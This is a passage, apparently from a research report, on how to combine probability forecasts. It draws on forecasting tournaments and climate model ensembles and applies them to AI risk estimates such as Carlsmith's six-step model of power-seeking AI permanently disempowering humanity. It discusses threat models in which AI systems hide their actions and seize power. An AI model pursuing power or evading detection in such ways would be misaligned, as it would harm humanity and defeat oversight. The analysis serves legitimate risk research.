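The closest tests to AI forecasting are tournaments in which people estimate the probabilities of political events. The largest began in 2011, when a research agency of the US intelligence services had five university teams compete to produce the most accurate forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning team's first two years. The team started the first year with 2,246 participants and the second with 1,648, and scored them on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

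The researchers randomly assigned most participants to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. They also put the best 2% of forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. The scores below are from the second year. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
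|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

People in teams could share articles and explain their reasoning, and they were more accurate than people who worked alone. In the first year, participants who worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts did better than those who worked alone without seeing it, and worse than those in teams. This supports the economists who prefer combining information to combining forecasts. However, these are the scores of individuals, so they do not show whether the average of a team's forecasts would beat the average of the same number of independent ones.

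Mellers and colleagues used discussion and also combined forecasts mathematically. Their best method gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts, and moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1.

### Pushing averages towards 0 or 1

This last step is called extremising. A common way to do it is to take the geometric mean of the odds and raise it to a power greater than 1:

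extremised odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(a/n)

where o₁ to oₙ are the forecasters' odds and a is the power. A value of 1 gives the ordinary logarithmic pool. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a method of this type with a single adjustable parameter. They tested it on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several widely used alternatives.

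*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving an average forecast closer to 0 or 1 improves its accuracy. One reason is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end pull the average towards the middle. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.95, but one forecaster's odds are four times too high and another's are four times too low. Their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.83, which average to 0.91. The geometric mean of their odds gives 0.95, so it does not need this correction.

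At the low end, the same effect makes averages too high. If the evidence supports 0.02 and two forecasters make the same errors as before, their average is 0.04. Part of a panel's average risk estimate could therefore come from noise in the answers of people who basically agree with Model B.

The other reason is that forecasters allow for what they don't know. An average does not combine their separate evidence, so it is too cautious, as in the earlier example of two forecasters with independent clues. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of different forecasts is always suboptimal, because no possible set of information would lead a rational forecaster to it. Like the earlier theorem on calibration, this result does not cover forecasters with the wrong model.

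If the forecasters have all seen the same evidence, their average doesn't need extremising. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the best amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Someone has to choose the power, and a forum essay, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, gives this extra freedom as a reason for scepticism. On geopolitical questions, researchers can choose the value that worked best on questions that have already resolved.

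The push can also go in the wrong direction. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues argue that forecasts should move away from the base rate, the probability everyone would give before seeing any particular evidence, rather than away from 50%. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a forecast of 40% there is more extreme than one of 30%, even though it is closer to 50%.

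One of their models shows how this works for loans. Suppose two analysts start with a default rate of 10%, which they give the same weight as ten past cases. Each then sees ten different borrowers, of whom three default, and raises the estimate to (1 + 3)/20 = 0.20. Someone who saw all twenty borrowers would estimate (1 + 6)/30 = 0.23. The right combined forecast is therefore higher than either analyst's, whereas extremising away from 0.5 would have produced one below 0.20. If both analysts had seen the same ten borrowers, the right combined forecast would be 0.20.

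Lichtendahl and colleagues tested another version of their method by combining forecasts of mortgage defaults and defective used cars from several statistical and machine-learning programs. This version was more accurate than existing methods. They also found that the best combination can be less extreme than the average, especially when the forecasters share much of their information.

For AI risk, the choice of base rate could matter more than anything else in the calculation, and forecasters have no data to settle it. Suppose two forecasters have separate evidence and both put the risk at 0.21. If they started from a base rate of 0.5, each has seen evidence against catastrophe, and their combined estimate is 0.07. If they started from 0.05, each has seen evidence for it, and the combined estimate is 0.57.

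### Do the same conditions hold for AI risk?

In each of these tests, the forecasters were all predicting the same outcome. Passenger miles in a given month mean the same thing in every model, and the tournament's questions had deadlines. A panel on AI risk can largely ensure that its members predict the same outcome by defining catastrophe precisely and setting a date. This is harder for the steps that lead to catastrophe, such as detection, which means different things in Models A and B.

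The tests also had many outcomes. Even a few would help a lot in deciding between Models A and B. If ten independent civilisations had developed advanced AI and none had suffered a catastrophe, the evidence would favour Model B by about 135 to 1. But there is only one case, and in the worst outcome nobody would be left to score the forecasts. We therefore cannot use the tournament evidence to determine what weights the two models should get, how far to extremise, or whether averaging improves forecasts of this event at all. The lack of outcomes is an equal problem for someone who extends a model, because they cannot show that the extension predicts better.

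Averaging also works best when forecasters make different mistakes. If n forecasts have an error variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If forecasts have equal error variance and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging two forecasts reduces the variance to 0.75 of a single forecast's, averaging three reduces it to 0.67, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505. Adding more forecasts can't reduce it below 0.5. This fits an early finding in Clemen's review that most of the benefit came from the first two or three forecasts.

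People who forecast AI risk often read the same papers and know each other, so their errors are probably correlated. Lichtendahl and colleagues warn that statistical models can also pick up the same features from their training data. This is a concern when pooling forecasts from language models, since developers train many of these models on much of the same text. Averaging a hundred answers from one model might remove the random variation, but not an error they all share.

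A large panel divided between Models A and B has a similar problem. Averaging the forecasts of everyone who accepts the same model should cancel some of their individual mistakes about its parameters, and the tournament results are a reasonable argument for averaging within each camp. But adding more forecasters from both camps in equal numbers only makes the overall average a more precise estimate of 0.21, without helping to settle which model is right.

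*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) divides the benefits of combining forecasts into reducing bias, reducing noise and gathering information. Averaging within each camp reduces noise, but the disagreement between the camps is about how detection works, so it is not noise.

The remaining condition is that the world should not change too abruptly. Hendry and Clements expect most economic forecasts to err in the same direction when an unexpected break occurs, in which case averaging them will not help much. In a small example from the tournament, forecasters estimated the probability that a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast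 guard officer, which counted as such a death. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, and both did far worse than they would have by answering 50%.

Hendry and Clements are more optimistic about averaging after a break, because some models adapt faster than others. A model that another one encompassed before the break may even become the best one afterwards, which is a reason not to discard it. Economists can keep every model in the average while they find out how the economy has changed. Model A describes a different sort of break, in which AI systems become able to hide what they are doing and may cause a permanent catastrophe. If Model A is right, forecasters may have no time afterwards to adjust.

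## Climate model ensembles and the signal lost in their mean

Climate scientists, like people who forecast AI risk, can't check their forecasts against outcomes before governments have to act. They forecast conditions decades ahead, in a world warmer than any that people have measured. For years they mostly reported the average of many models, and they have studied in detail what that average leaves out.

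A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move through it. It applies the laws of physics to anything larger than a grid cell and uses approximate rules for smaller things, such as clouds. An ensemble is a set of models that researchers run on the same question. The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres around the world run the same experiments. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, analysed the project's third phase, which had 23 models from 16 institutions.

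### A sample that nobody designed

These models are neither a random nor a systematic sample of possible models. Any centre with interest and money can take part, and most submit only the version they consider best. The ensemble is therefore a collection of best guesses and may not cover the extremes. Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, suspects that social pressure narrows it further, because it is easier to be near the middle of the range on quantities that nobody can measure.

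The choice of models can reverse a result. In the third phase, the range of warming by 2100 looked wider for two lower-emission scenarios than for the highest one, although uncertainty should grow with warming. This happened because fewer models had run the highest scenario. When researchers kept only the models that had run all three, the ranges for the lower scenarios became much narrower.

The models are also not independent. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, point out that centres share large pieces of code. For example, some American, British and Canadian models use the same method to calculate how radiation passes through cloudy air. Some centres also submit several versions of one model, which gives them extra weight in an equal average. Knutti cites estimates that the models in CMIP's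 third phase behaved like only five to ten independent ones, and compares the problem to reading a second newspaper's weather forecast, which adds little if both papers get their forecast from the same weather model.

### What the average gets right

The multi-model mean averages the models' maps point by point. For several generations of models, it has matched observations of the present climate better than any single model on most variables. This is the main evidence for averaging in climate science.

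The improvement has a limit, because the models' errors are correlated. Knutti and colleagues found that the errors in present-day surface temperature fit the variance formula for correlated forecasts from the previous section. Even with infinitely many models of the same quality, about half of the typical bias would remain. A correlation of 0.25 gives roughly their results, if the error is the square root of the variance and a single model's error is 1:

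| Models in the average | Error if independent | Error with a correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 |

Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first five models. The largest errors shrink the least, because they come from processes that many models represent badly in the same way, such as the effects of mountains too small for the grid. An average of the few models that best matched observed temperatures did better than the average of all the models.

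How much adding models should reduce uncertainty about the future depends on how we interpret them. If each model is the truth plus a random error, the average becomes more certain as models are added, as it would with repeated measurements. If one model is right and nobody knows which, adding more does not narrow the range. The colleague thinks of Models A and B in this second way. Knutti and colleagues note that many statistical methods nevertheless assume independent errors, so their estimates of uncertainty shrink with every added model.

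### Drying that disappears from the map

Suppose one climate model predicts that the north of a country will lose 30% of its rainfall and the south will lose none, while another predicts the reverse. Averaging the two gives a 15% loss everywhere. If crops fail when rainfall drops by 25%, each model predicts failure across half the country, but the average predicts none.

Something similar happens with real climate models. They broadly agree that warming will dry the subtropics and make high latitudes wetter, but they put the largest changes in slightly different places, and in some areas they disagree about whether rainfall will increase or decrease. Knutti and colleagues calculated how rainfall changes per degree of global warming in 22 models, on land between 60° south and 60° north. In almost every model, annual rainfall falls by more than 15% per degree in some places, and dry-season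 rainfall falls by more than 20% per degree in some places. The multi-model mean shows no drying this severe anywhere.

They then worked out, for each model, what share of the land would experience each amount of change, and averaged these distributions instead of the maps. The averaged distribution was about 50% wider than the one from the average map. They conclude that if one of the models is right but nobody knows which, the expected change is 50% larger than the average map suggests. The harm could be greater still, since plants die once conditions pass certain thresholds.

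Averaging the distributions, known as linear pooling, correctly shows that half the land in the invented country loses 30% of its rainfall. But it no longer shows which half, so a farmer deciding whether to dig a well needs the separate maps.

Some of the signal lost in the mean may be random weather, which every model run contains. Katzenberger and colleagues count the removal of this noise as a major advantage of averaging. If a model's driest spot were just a run of dry years, averaging should remove it. Knutti and colleagues reduced this problem by using trends from 1900 to 2100, so most of the loss probably comes from real differences between the models, although some random variation will remain.

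### Averages that break the laws of physics

An average of several models may also describe a climate that could not exist. If two variables have a nonlinear relationship, their averages across models generally do not satisfy it, even when the values in each model do.

Averaging two physically consistent predictions can produce an inconsistent one. In an exaggerated example, one model predicts saturated air at 10 °C, with about 9.4 grams of water vapour per cubic metre, and another predicts saturated air at 30 °C, with about 30.4 grams. The averages are 20 °C and 19.9 grams, but a cubic metre of air at 20 °C can hold only about 17.3 grams.

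The problem is worse if a system has two stable states. An ocean current, for example, might either keep flowing or collapse. If half the models predict each outcome, their average is a current at half strength, which may be impossible. Knutti and colleagues think such problems may not be serious for most large-scale climate projections, provided the changes are not too big. They could matter more for Models A and B if detection also has two stable states. It might, because institutions that catch failures early can learn from them and improve, while institutions that fall behind may never catch up.

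### Why better weights are hard to find

It is hard to tell which models predict the future well, and so hard to improve the average by giving those models more weight. Knutti and colleagues compared the models' errors in present-day temperature with the warming they predict for the end of this century, and found almost no correlation. When they used a ranking based on 37 observed features of the climate to pick the best half of the models, those models' predictions of future rainfall differed about as much as those of a random half would.

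This is partly because modellers have already used many of the same observations to build and adjust their models. Models can also match the past for different reasons. Knutti gives the example of aerosols, small particles that mostly cool the planet. Suppose the world has warmed by 1 °C. In one model, this is the result of 1.5 °C of greenhouse warming minus 0.5 °C of aerosol cooling, and in another, 1.1 °C minus 0.1 °C. If greenhouse warming doubles and the air becomes clean, the first model predicts a total of 3 °C and the second 2.2 °C. Both models fit the temperature record, but measurements of aerosol cooling could distinguish them.

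Knutti and colleagues warn that overconfidence from improper weighting may do more damage than the information lost by weighting models equally or not combining them at all. Choosing about five models out of twenty, even at random, tends to narrow the range of forecasts, and a planner could mistake this effect of a smaller sample for better knowledge. A city that builds its flood defences for a falsely narrow range may be worse off than one that knows only the vague average.

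### The end of "one model, one vote"

By the sixth phase of CMIP, giving every model equal weight had become hard to defend. The dispute was about climate sensitivity, or how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5 °C. A review of evidence from temperature records, ancient climates and physical processes had meanwhile found a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between 2.6 and 4.1 °C. The new models' average has also warmed about 25% faster than the real world over the past 55 years, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*.

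For global temperature in its Sixth Assessment Report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, combined three studies that had weighted models by how well they matched past warming, instead of using the plain average. It also used a much simpler model, adjusted to fit the best estimate of climate sensitivity. The resulting forecast for 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average, depending on the emissions scenario. In Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather says the IPCC "sort of killed model democracy", the practice of giving every model equal weight.

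The evidence against the hot models came largely from outside the ensemble. Counting models could not have provided it, because the share of hot models depends on how many centres happened to build one. Carbon Brief still recommends using the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes, such as a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, which it considers more than 5% likely.

Weights that improve forecasts of one variable may not improve forecasts of another. In *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024) weighted models by how well the models reproduced past global temperature. This improved predictions of global rainfall, though it may also have made them overconfident. It reduced errors in regional temperature across most of the world, but reduced errors in regional rainfall only in some places. Collins (2017),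 in *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, had already warned that weighting would be much harder for rainfall, partly because all the models share some rainfall biases.

Dropping the hot models altogether also loses information. A simple filter that reproduces the IPCC's forecast removes 40% or 60% of the ensemble, depending on the measure of sensitivity. The Government of British Columbia, which uses a subset of eight models for regional analysis, acknowledges that this discards valuable information from advanced models with proven skill. Projections of future drought in the North American southwest, for example, have little to do with a model's climate sensitivity, so a hot model may be as informative about drought there as any other. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* (2023) uses Bayesian model averaging with evidence about sensitivity to avoid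 rejecting models outright.

Another way to keep every model, recommended by Carbon Brief, is to compare them at the same level of warming instead of in the same year. For example, researchers can compare rainfall in the years when each model reaches 2 °C of warming, whether that happens in the 2040s or the 2070s. This gives a forecast conditional on 2 °C of warming, and a separate forecast that discounts the hot models estimates when the world will reach that level. The method works less well if the speed of warming also matters.

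### Grouping models by what drives them

Another option is to sort the models into groups and report each group separately. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2023) did this in *A clustering-based multi-model ensemble projection* for rainfall in East China, using 28 models from the sixth phase. The models disagreed so much about South China that their average there was unreliable. The researchers used a computer program to sort the models into four groups by the pattern of rainfall change they predicted between 1995–2014 and 2046–2065, then looked for the physical causes of the differences.

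| Models in group | Where the equatorial Pacific warms most in summer | Annual change in rain (mm per day) | Summer half-year | Winter half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | East | +0.51 | +0.73 | +0.32 |
| 7 | Centre | −0.01 | +0.17 | −0.19 |
| 10 | Centre | +0.20 | +0.24 | +0.15 |
| 7 | East, but weakly | +0.23 | +0.35 | +0.10 |

Weighted by the number of models, the average annual change in rainfall is about +0.20 mm per day. This average hides one group of models with two and a half times that increase and another with almost no change (−0.01 mm per day). The second group's figure is also misleading, because it averages wetter summers and drier winters, and a reservoir manager would have to prepare for both.

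Different patterns of warming in the Pacific probably cause the summer differences. Extra warming in the east favours winds that carry moisture into South China, while extra warming in the centre favours winds that keep it away. People can measure where the Pacific is warming and use that as a sign of which group's projection is more likely, but the average gives them no such sign to watch for.

Zhao and colleagues treat each group's share of the models as its probability, so a group of seven gets 25%. This is hard to justify, because the share would rise if another centre submitted a copy of one of those seven models. They also grouped the models by rainfall pattern and identified the mechanisms afterwards, so the mechanisms are plausible explanations that still need testing on other models.

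### Storylines

Some climate scientists avoid such probabilities. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018), in *Storylines*, define a storyline as a physically self-consistent course of past events or of plausible future ones. They assign it no probability in advance and focus on what drives the events and how plausible those drivers are. They object to the multi-model mean because it can produce a "washed-out response" that matches none of the models. Shepherd (2019), in *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, limits this criticism, arguing that statements of confidence work well for the global effects of extra heat but not for changes in atmospheric circulation, such as shifting winds and storm tracks.

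A storyline can include an event that is missing from every model. In October 2011, heavy snow fell in the Swiss Alps, and two days later warm air and heavy rain melted it. The resulting floods and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Forecasters had missed the event because their models did not capture an air current inside one valley. Averaging those models would not have revealed the flood, but planners can build a storyline from what happened and ask what a warmer atmosphere would change.

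Storylines may also make people more likely to prepare. New York had studies of how specific hypothetical hurricanes would flood its subway. Shepherd and colleagues report that the transit authority acted on these studies by removing signal equipment from the tunnels before Hurricane Sandy, which may have let most of the subway reopen within a week instead of a month. But the city had not made the expensive investments that the studies recommended. A new station costing about $550 million opened in 2009 without substantial flood protection, and it flooded during Sandy and was out of use for five years.

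A storyline without a probability cannot settle how much to spend on protection. Knutti and colleagues add that readers may assume a few illustrative cases are equally likely, even if nobody says so. Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues write in *Varieties of approaches to constructing physical climate storylines* that scientists also build storylines in different ways for different purposes.

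### Using observations to test the mechanism

Disagreement between models can be useful. When snow melts, it exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming. Models that simulate a strong effect every spring also tend to simulate a strong one over decades. Because the models differ, scientists can see this relationship and use it to estimate the long-term effect from satellite measurements of the spring effect.

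Climate scientists call this an emergent constraint. They take a present-day quantity x and a future change Δy from every model, and fit a line through the points:

Δy = a + bx

Putting the measured value of x into the equation gives a forecast of Δy. If the models agreed on x, there would be no line to fit. Averaging the models instead treats their differences as errors to cancel.

The method requires the correlation to reflect a real process. If all the models use the same approximate rule for snow, that rule alone may produce the correlation, and the forecast will be precise but wrong. Katzenberger and colleagues warn that emergent constraints can produce overconfident predictions for reasons like this. They also describe a related method that uses several measurements. In tests on simulated data, it predicted Antarctic ozone better than the unweighted average.

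A newer method weights models by their causal structure. Katzenberger and colleagues describe work from 2025 by Kevin Debeire and others, who used an algorithm to infer networks of cause and effect from observations and from each model's output. A model gets more weight if its network resembles the observed one and differs from those of the other models. This guards against models that get the right answer because their errors cancel. In some models, for instance, errors in cloud cover partly offset errors in the amount of water in the clouds.

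Katzenberger and colleagues wrote their guidance with the seventh phase of CMIP in mind, and do not think any single method suits every question. They suggest using at least five models as a starting point. In one study they cite, subsets of two or three models showed warming after a volcanic eruption, although the known response is cooling. They want researchers to report how all the available models perform before ranking or weighting any, and to judge the models on processes that matter for the question. They accept the mean for long-term trends but are wary of it for extremes. They would exclude an outlier mainly when it is known to be deeply flawed, because an outlier may be the only model to show a severe but possible outcome.

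### How far the comparison with AI risk goes

Forecasts of AI risk are also a sample nobody designed. The forecasters took part because they were interested or invited, so the number who accept Model A is poor evidence for it, just as the number of hot models is poor evidence for high climate sensitivity.

An average can also hide a danger that every forecaster expects. Suppose five forecasters each see a 40% chance of an AI disaster, but each in a different area (the power grid, finance, weapons, biology or politics). Averaging their forecasts gives a risk of 8% in each area, so a government that prepares only for risks above 10% would not prepare for any of them.

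Comparing climate models at the same level of warming also has a possible counterpart in AI forecasting. Forecasters could say what they expect once AI systems can do a given kind of work, and predict the date separately. The speed of change would complicate this more than it does rainfall projections, because institutions may cope with AI systems if they have ten years to adapt, but be overwhelmed by the same systems if they have only one.

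The comparison fails because climate models share a common core that models A and B lack. All climate models conserve energy and mass, and they differ mainly in how they approximate processes they cannot calculate directly. Knutti says that scientists therefore usually regard them as complementary rather than incompatible. Averaging them can cancel some errors around a description that is already roughly right. Models A and B instead give conflicting rules for detection. Their errors might be less correlated as a result, which normally helps an average, but that does not make the midpoint between two conflicting rules a good description of anything.

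Climate scientists also have much more to test their models against, including long temperature records and evidence from ice ages. A degree of warming means the same thing in every model, and they could fit a line through more than twenty models to find an emergent constraint. AI risk has only a handful of accounts, mostly in words, and those accounts may give the same predictions for everything measurable today.

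Climate scientists usually run their models separately for each emissions scenario and give the scenarios no probabilities, because future emissions depend on human choices. In AI risk, Models A and B differ partly over human choices, namely what institutions will do. A forecaster who followed the climate scientists' practice would report one risk if governments require strict testing of AI systems and another if they do not, rather than averaging over those choices.

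## Explicit AI risk models that blend different arguments

Most accounts of AI risk are given only in words, but a few people have turned theirs into models with a number for every step. The models from before 2025 are now mostly out of date because AI has advanced faster than they assumed, but their structure is still worth examining because later estimates often reuse it.

### Six steps to catastrophe

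Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument has six steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have come true:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, make plans, and understand how power would help them | 65% |
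| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

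The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip a step. Using low or high estimates throughout gives a range from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new numbers for the steps, so readers cannot tell which part of the argument had become more convincing.

Readers can use the steps to work out how some kinds of news would change the risk. If the first two steps come true, the risk rises to 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. But this calculation leaves step 3 at 40%, which is probably a mistake. Carlsmith remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for, so the 40% is already an average over early and late arrival. Suppose it is the average of 60% for systems that arrive soon and 20% for systems that arrive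 decades later. If they arrive soon, the risk is then about 15%.

The chain is less useful for judging policies, because a policy that lowers the probability of one step may also change the conditional probabilities of later steps. Suppose strict testing halves the probability of step 4. If step 5 stays at 40%, overall risk falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. But failures that get past strict testing may be unusually hard to stop. If that raises the probability of step 5 to 60%, overall risk falls only to 3.9%.

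Each step also averages over different routes to catastrophe. Participants in a later workshop on the model thought $1 trillion of damage was an odd halfway stage for some routes. An AI system that gains power legally, or all at once, might never cause such damage first. To answer step 4, a reader has to give one number that covers worlds where well-behaved AI systems help with defence, worlds where early accidents have led to strict rules, and worlds where everything happens too fast for either.

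### Two people answering the same questions

Carlsmith also wrote a version with only three steps, partly to check whether the number of steps had affected the answer. It gives about 5% too, but the check is weak because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, answered the same three questions very differently in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

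| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build the systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 75% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 65% |
| Dangerous ones in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 57.5% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% | 28% |

Averaging the two final answers gives 41%, while averaging step by step gives 28%. As in the earlier example with Models A and B, the first figure is higher because one person gives the higher probability at every step.

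Another problem with the step-by-step average is that the 65% and 85% in the first row are answers to slightly different questions. Soares had in mind any AI capable of long and deep chains of reasoning, rather than systems that meet Carlsmith's definition of dangerous. Soares also considered strategic awareness less important than Carlsmith did, and thought that far more systems count as planners.

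The largest disagreement in the table comes from conflicting rules for how harm grows with ability. Soares argues that ability has thresholds. Getting 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine does not give you 90% of its effects, so AI systems could go from fairly harmless to lethal quite suddenly. Carlsmith replies that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and that crossing the Atlantic took many further improvements. Under Carlsmith's rule, governments would probably see serious but survivable failures first, whereas under Soares's they might see none. Neither 28% nor 41% would help a government decide whether to wait for such a warning.

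### A weighted average with outside views

In 2023, the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's six steps into an interactive program. Users enter their own probability for each step and can compare the result with those of reviewers invited to comment by Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked. The reviewers' median risk estimate was 9.15%, but their individual estimates varied very widely.

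The program then blends the six-step estimates with outside views. The user enters two "credences", numbers from 0 to 1 for how strongly some general considerations support the prediction of catastrophe. One consideration is that humans displaced other species, so a more intelligent newcomer might displace humans. Others are that many past predictions of extinction were wrong, that this century would have to be unusually important, and that forecasts of distant events and revolutionary technologies have often failed. The user picks both numbers after reading these considerations, and the program does not calculate anything from the considerations themselves.

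If W is the weight on the six-step estimates, relative to a weight of 1 on the outside view, the final figure is

risk = (W × six-step risk + outside-view risk) / (W + 1)

Suppose a user takes 9.15% as the six-step risk and chooses an outside-view risk of 2%. Giving the six-step risk three times the weight of the outside-view risk produces an average of 7.4%. Workshop participants suggested equal weights, which give 5.6%.

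MTAIR's team admitted that merging the two kinds of argument in any deep way seemed close to impossible, so they treated them like the opinions of competing experts. But a poor record of past extinction forecasts is a reason to doubt the step-by-step account of how AI will develop, rather than a second account, and it may apply much more to some steps than to others. For example, someone might distrust long-range forecasts of politics but think that step 1 is nearly settled, and a single weight on the whole chain cannot represent that difference.

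The program preserves a lot of information. A user can look up every reviewer's answer to every step, change the weights, and see which answers matter most.

Even the program omits one kind of disagreement. A few entries are blank because the reviewers did not accept Carlsmith's six steps. Suppose five reviewers give risks of 1%, 5%, 9%, 20% and 40%, and two others reject the steps. The median of the five is 9%. If the two dissenters think advanced AI is almost certain to be fatal by some other route, the median of all seven is 20%. If they think the whole case for AI risk is confused and the risk is tiny, the median is 5%. The published median covers only reviewers who accepted the steps, so it leaves out the disagreement that averaging was supposed to deal with.

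### Why uncertainty seems to lower the risk

MTAIR also let users replace each step's probability with a range. With Carlsmith's numbers as the starting point, widening the ranges lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, although the mean barely changed.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose a catastrophe needs two things to happen, each with a probability of 0.5. The risk is 0.25. Now suppose each probability is independently either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. The risk is then 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81, each equally likely. The median has fallen to 0.09, but the mean is still 0.25. One low probability is enough to make the product small, so most combinations give a low risk, but a few very high ones keep the mean unchanged.

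The effect reverses if safety is what needs two things to happen:

| Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophe needs both things | Safety needs both things |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability is exactly 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Each is 0.1 or 0.9, independently: median | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Each is 0.1 or 0.9, independently: mean | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Both are 0.1 or both are 0.9: mean | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The reversal occurs because the second column describes a different world, in which one failure is enough for disaster. Rewording an argument does not cause it. Carlsmith rewrote the six steps as six ways to avoid catastrophe and got a 95% chance of avoiding it, which is equivalent to his original 5% chance of catastrophe. Wider ranges would have the same effect on both versions.

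The last row of the table matters more for decisions. For any two uncertain probabilities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov is the covariance, which is positive if x and y tend to be high together. The mean stays put only if the covariance is zero, as MTAIR's program assumes. Its team thought that this was probably false. Someone who believes that AI systems are hard to control will often also believe that people will fail to stop them, and if so, the independence assumption makes Carlsmith's chain look too safe.

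It also helps to explain why MTAIR's charts seem to contradict each other:

| What the chart contains | Result |
|---|---|
| Each reviewer's own risk | Median 9.15% |
| Risk from curves fitted to the reviewers' answers, step by step | Half the distribution below 1%, a tenth above 15% |
| A similar fitted distribution, plotted as the chance of exceeding each level | A tenth above 17%, a twentieth above 27% |
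| Carlsmith's answers with wider and wider ranges | Median falls from 5% to about 0.75% |

MTAIR's team described the second chart as giving a 50% probability that an expert would put the risk below 1%, but the actual experts' median was more than nine times as high. The fitted curves create imaginary experts by combining one person's view of step 3 with another's view of step 5, and many of these combinations contain at least one very low number. A real person's answers come from a single world model and may be high or low together.

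### Does this dissolve the risk?

An entry in a philanthropic fund's essay contest on AI risk used the same effect to argue that we probably live in a low-risk world. It used data from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, whose answers implied a risk of very roughly 10% to 50%. After allowing for uncertainty in every step, the essay gave a best estimate of 1.6% and concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

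The method came from a paper on why nobody has found alien civilisations, and it suits that problem. The probability that the number of other civilisations in our galaxy is below one depends on how much of the distribution lies at the low end, so more uncertainty makes an empty galaxy more likely. The probability of an AI catastrophe, however, is the mean over all the possibilities. Suppose Model B has a weight of 0.51 and Model A has 0.49. The median risk is 0.02, as though Model A did not exist, while the mean is about 0.21. Somebody deciding how much to spend on safety should use the mean.

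The essay is more convincing when it argues that funders should put less effort into estimating the overall probability and more into questions that would help show whether we are in a high-risk or low-risk world, especially whether people could stop an AI system that had already acquired substantial resources. This fits the earlier result that disagreement between models indicates how valuable research would be.

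*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) starts from the opposite structure. Soares, who posts as So8res, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% and thinks many things have to go right for people to survive. There must be some way to use AI that prevents disaster, and a leading organisation must know about it. That organisation needs enough time and has to avoid leaking the technology. Its researchers have to see every lethal problem in advance, and its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones.

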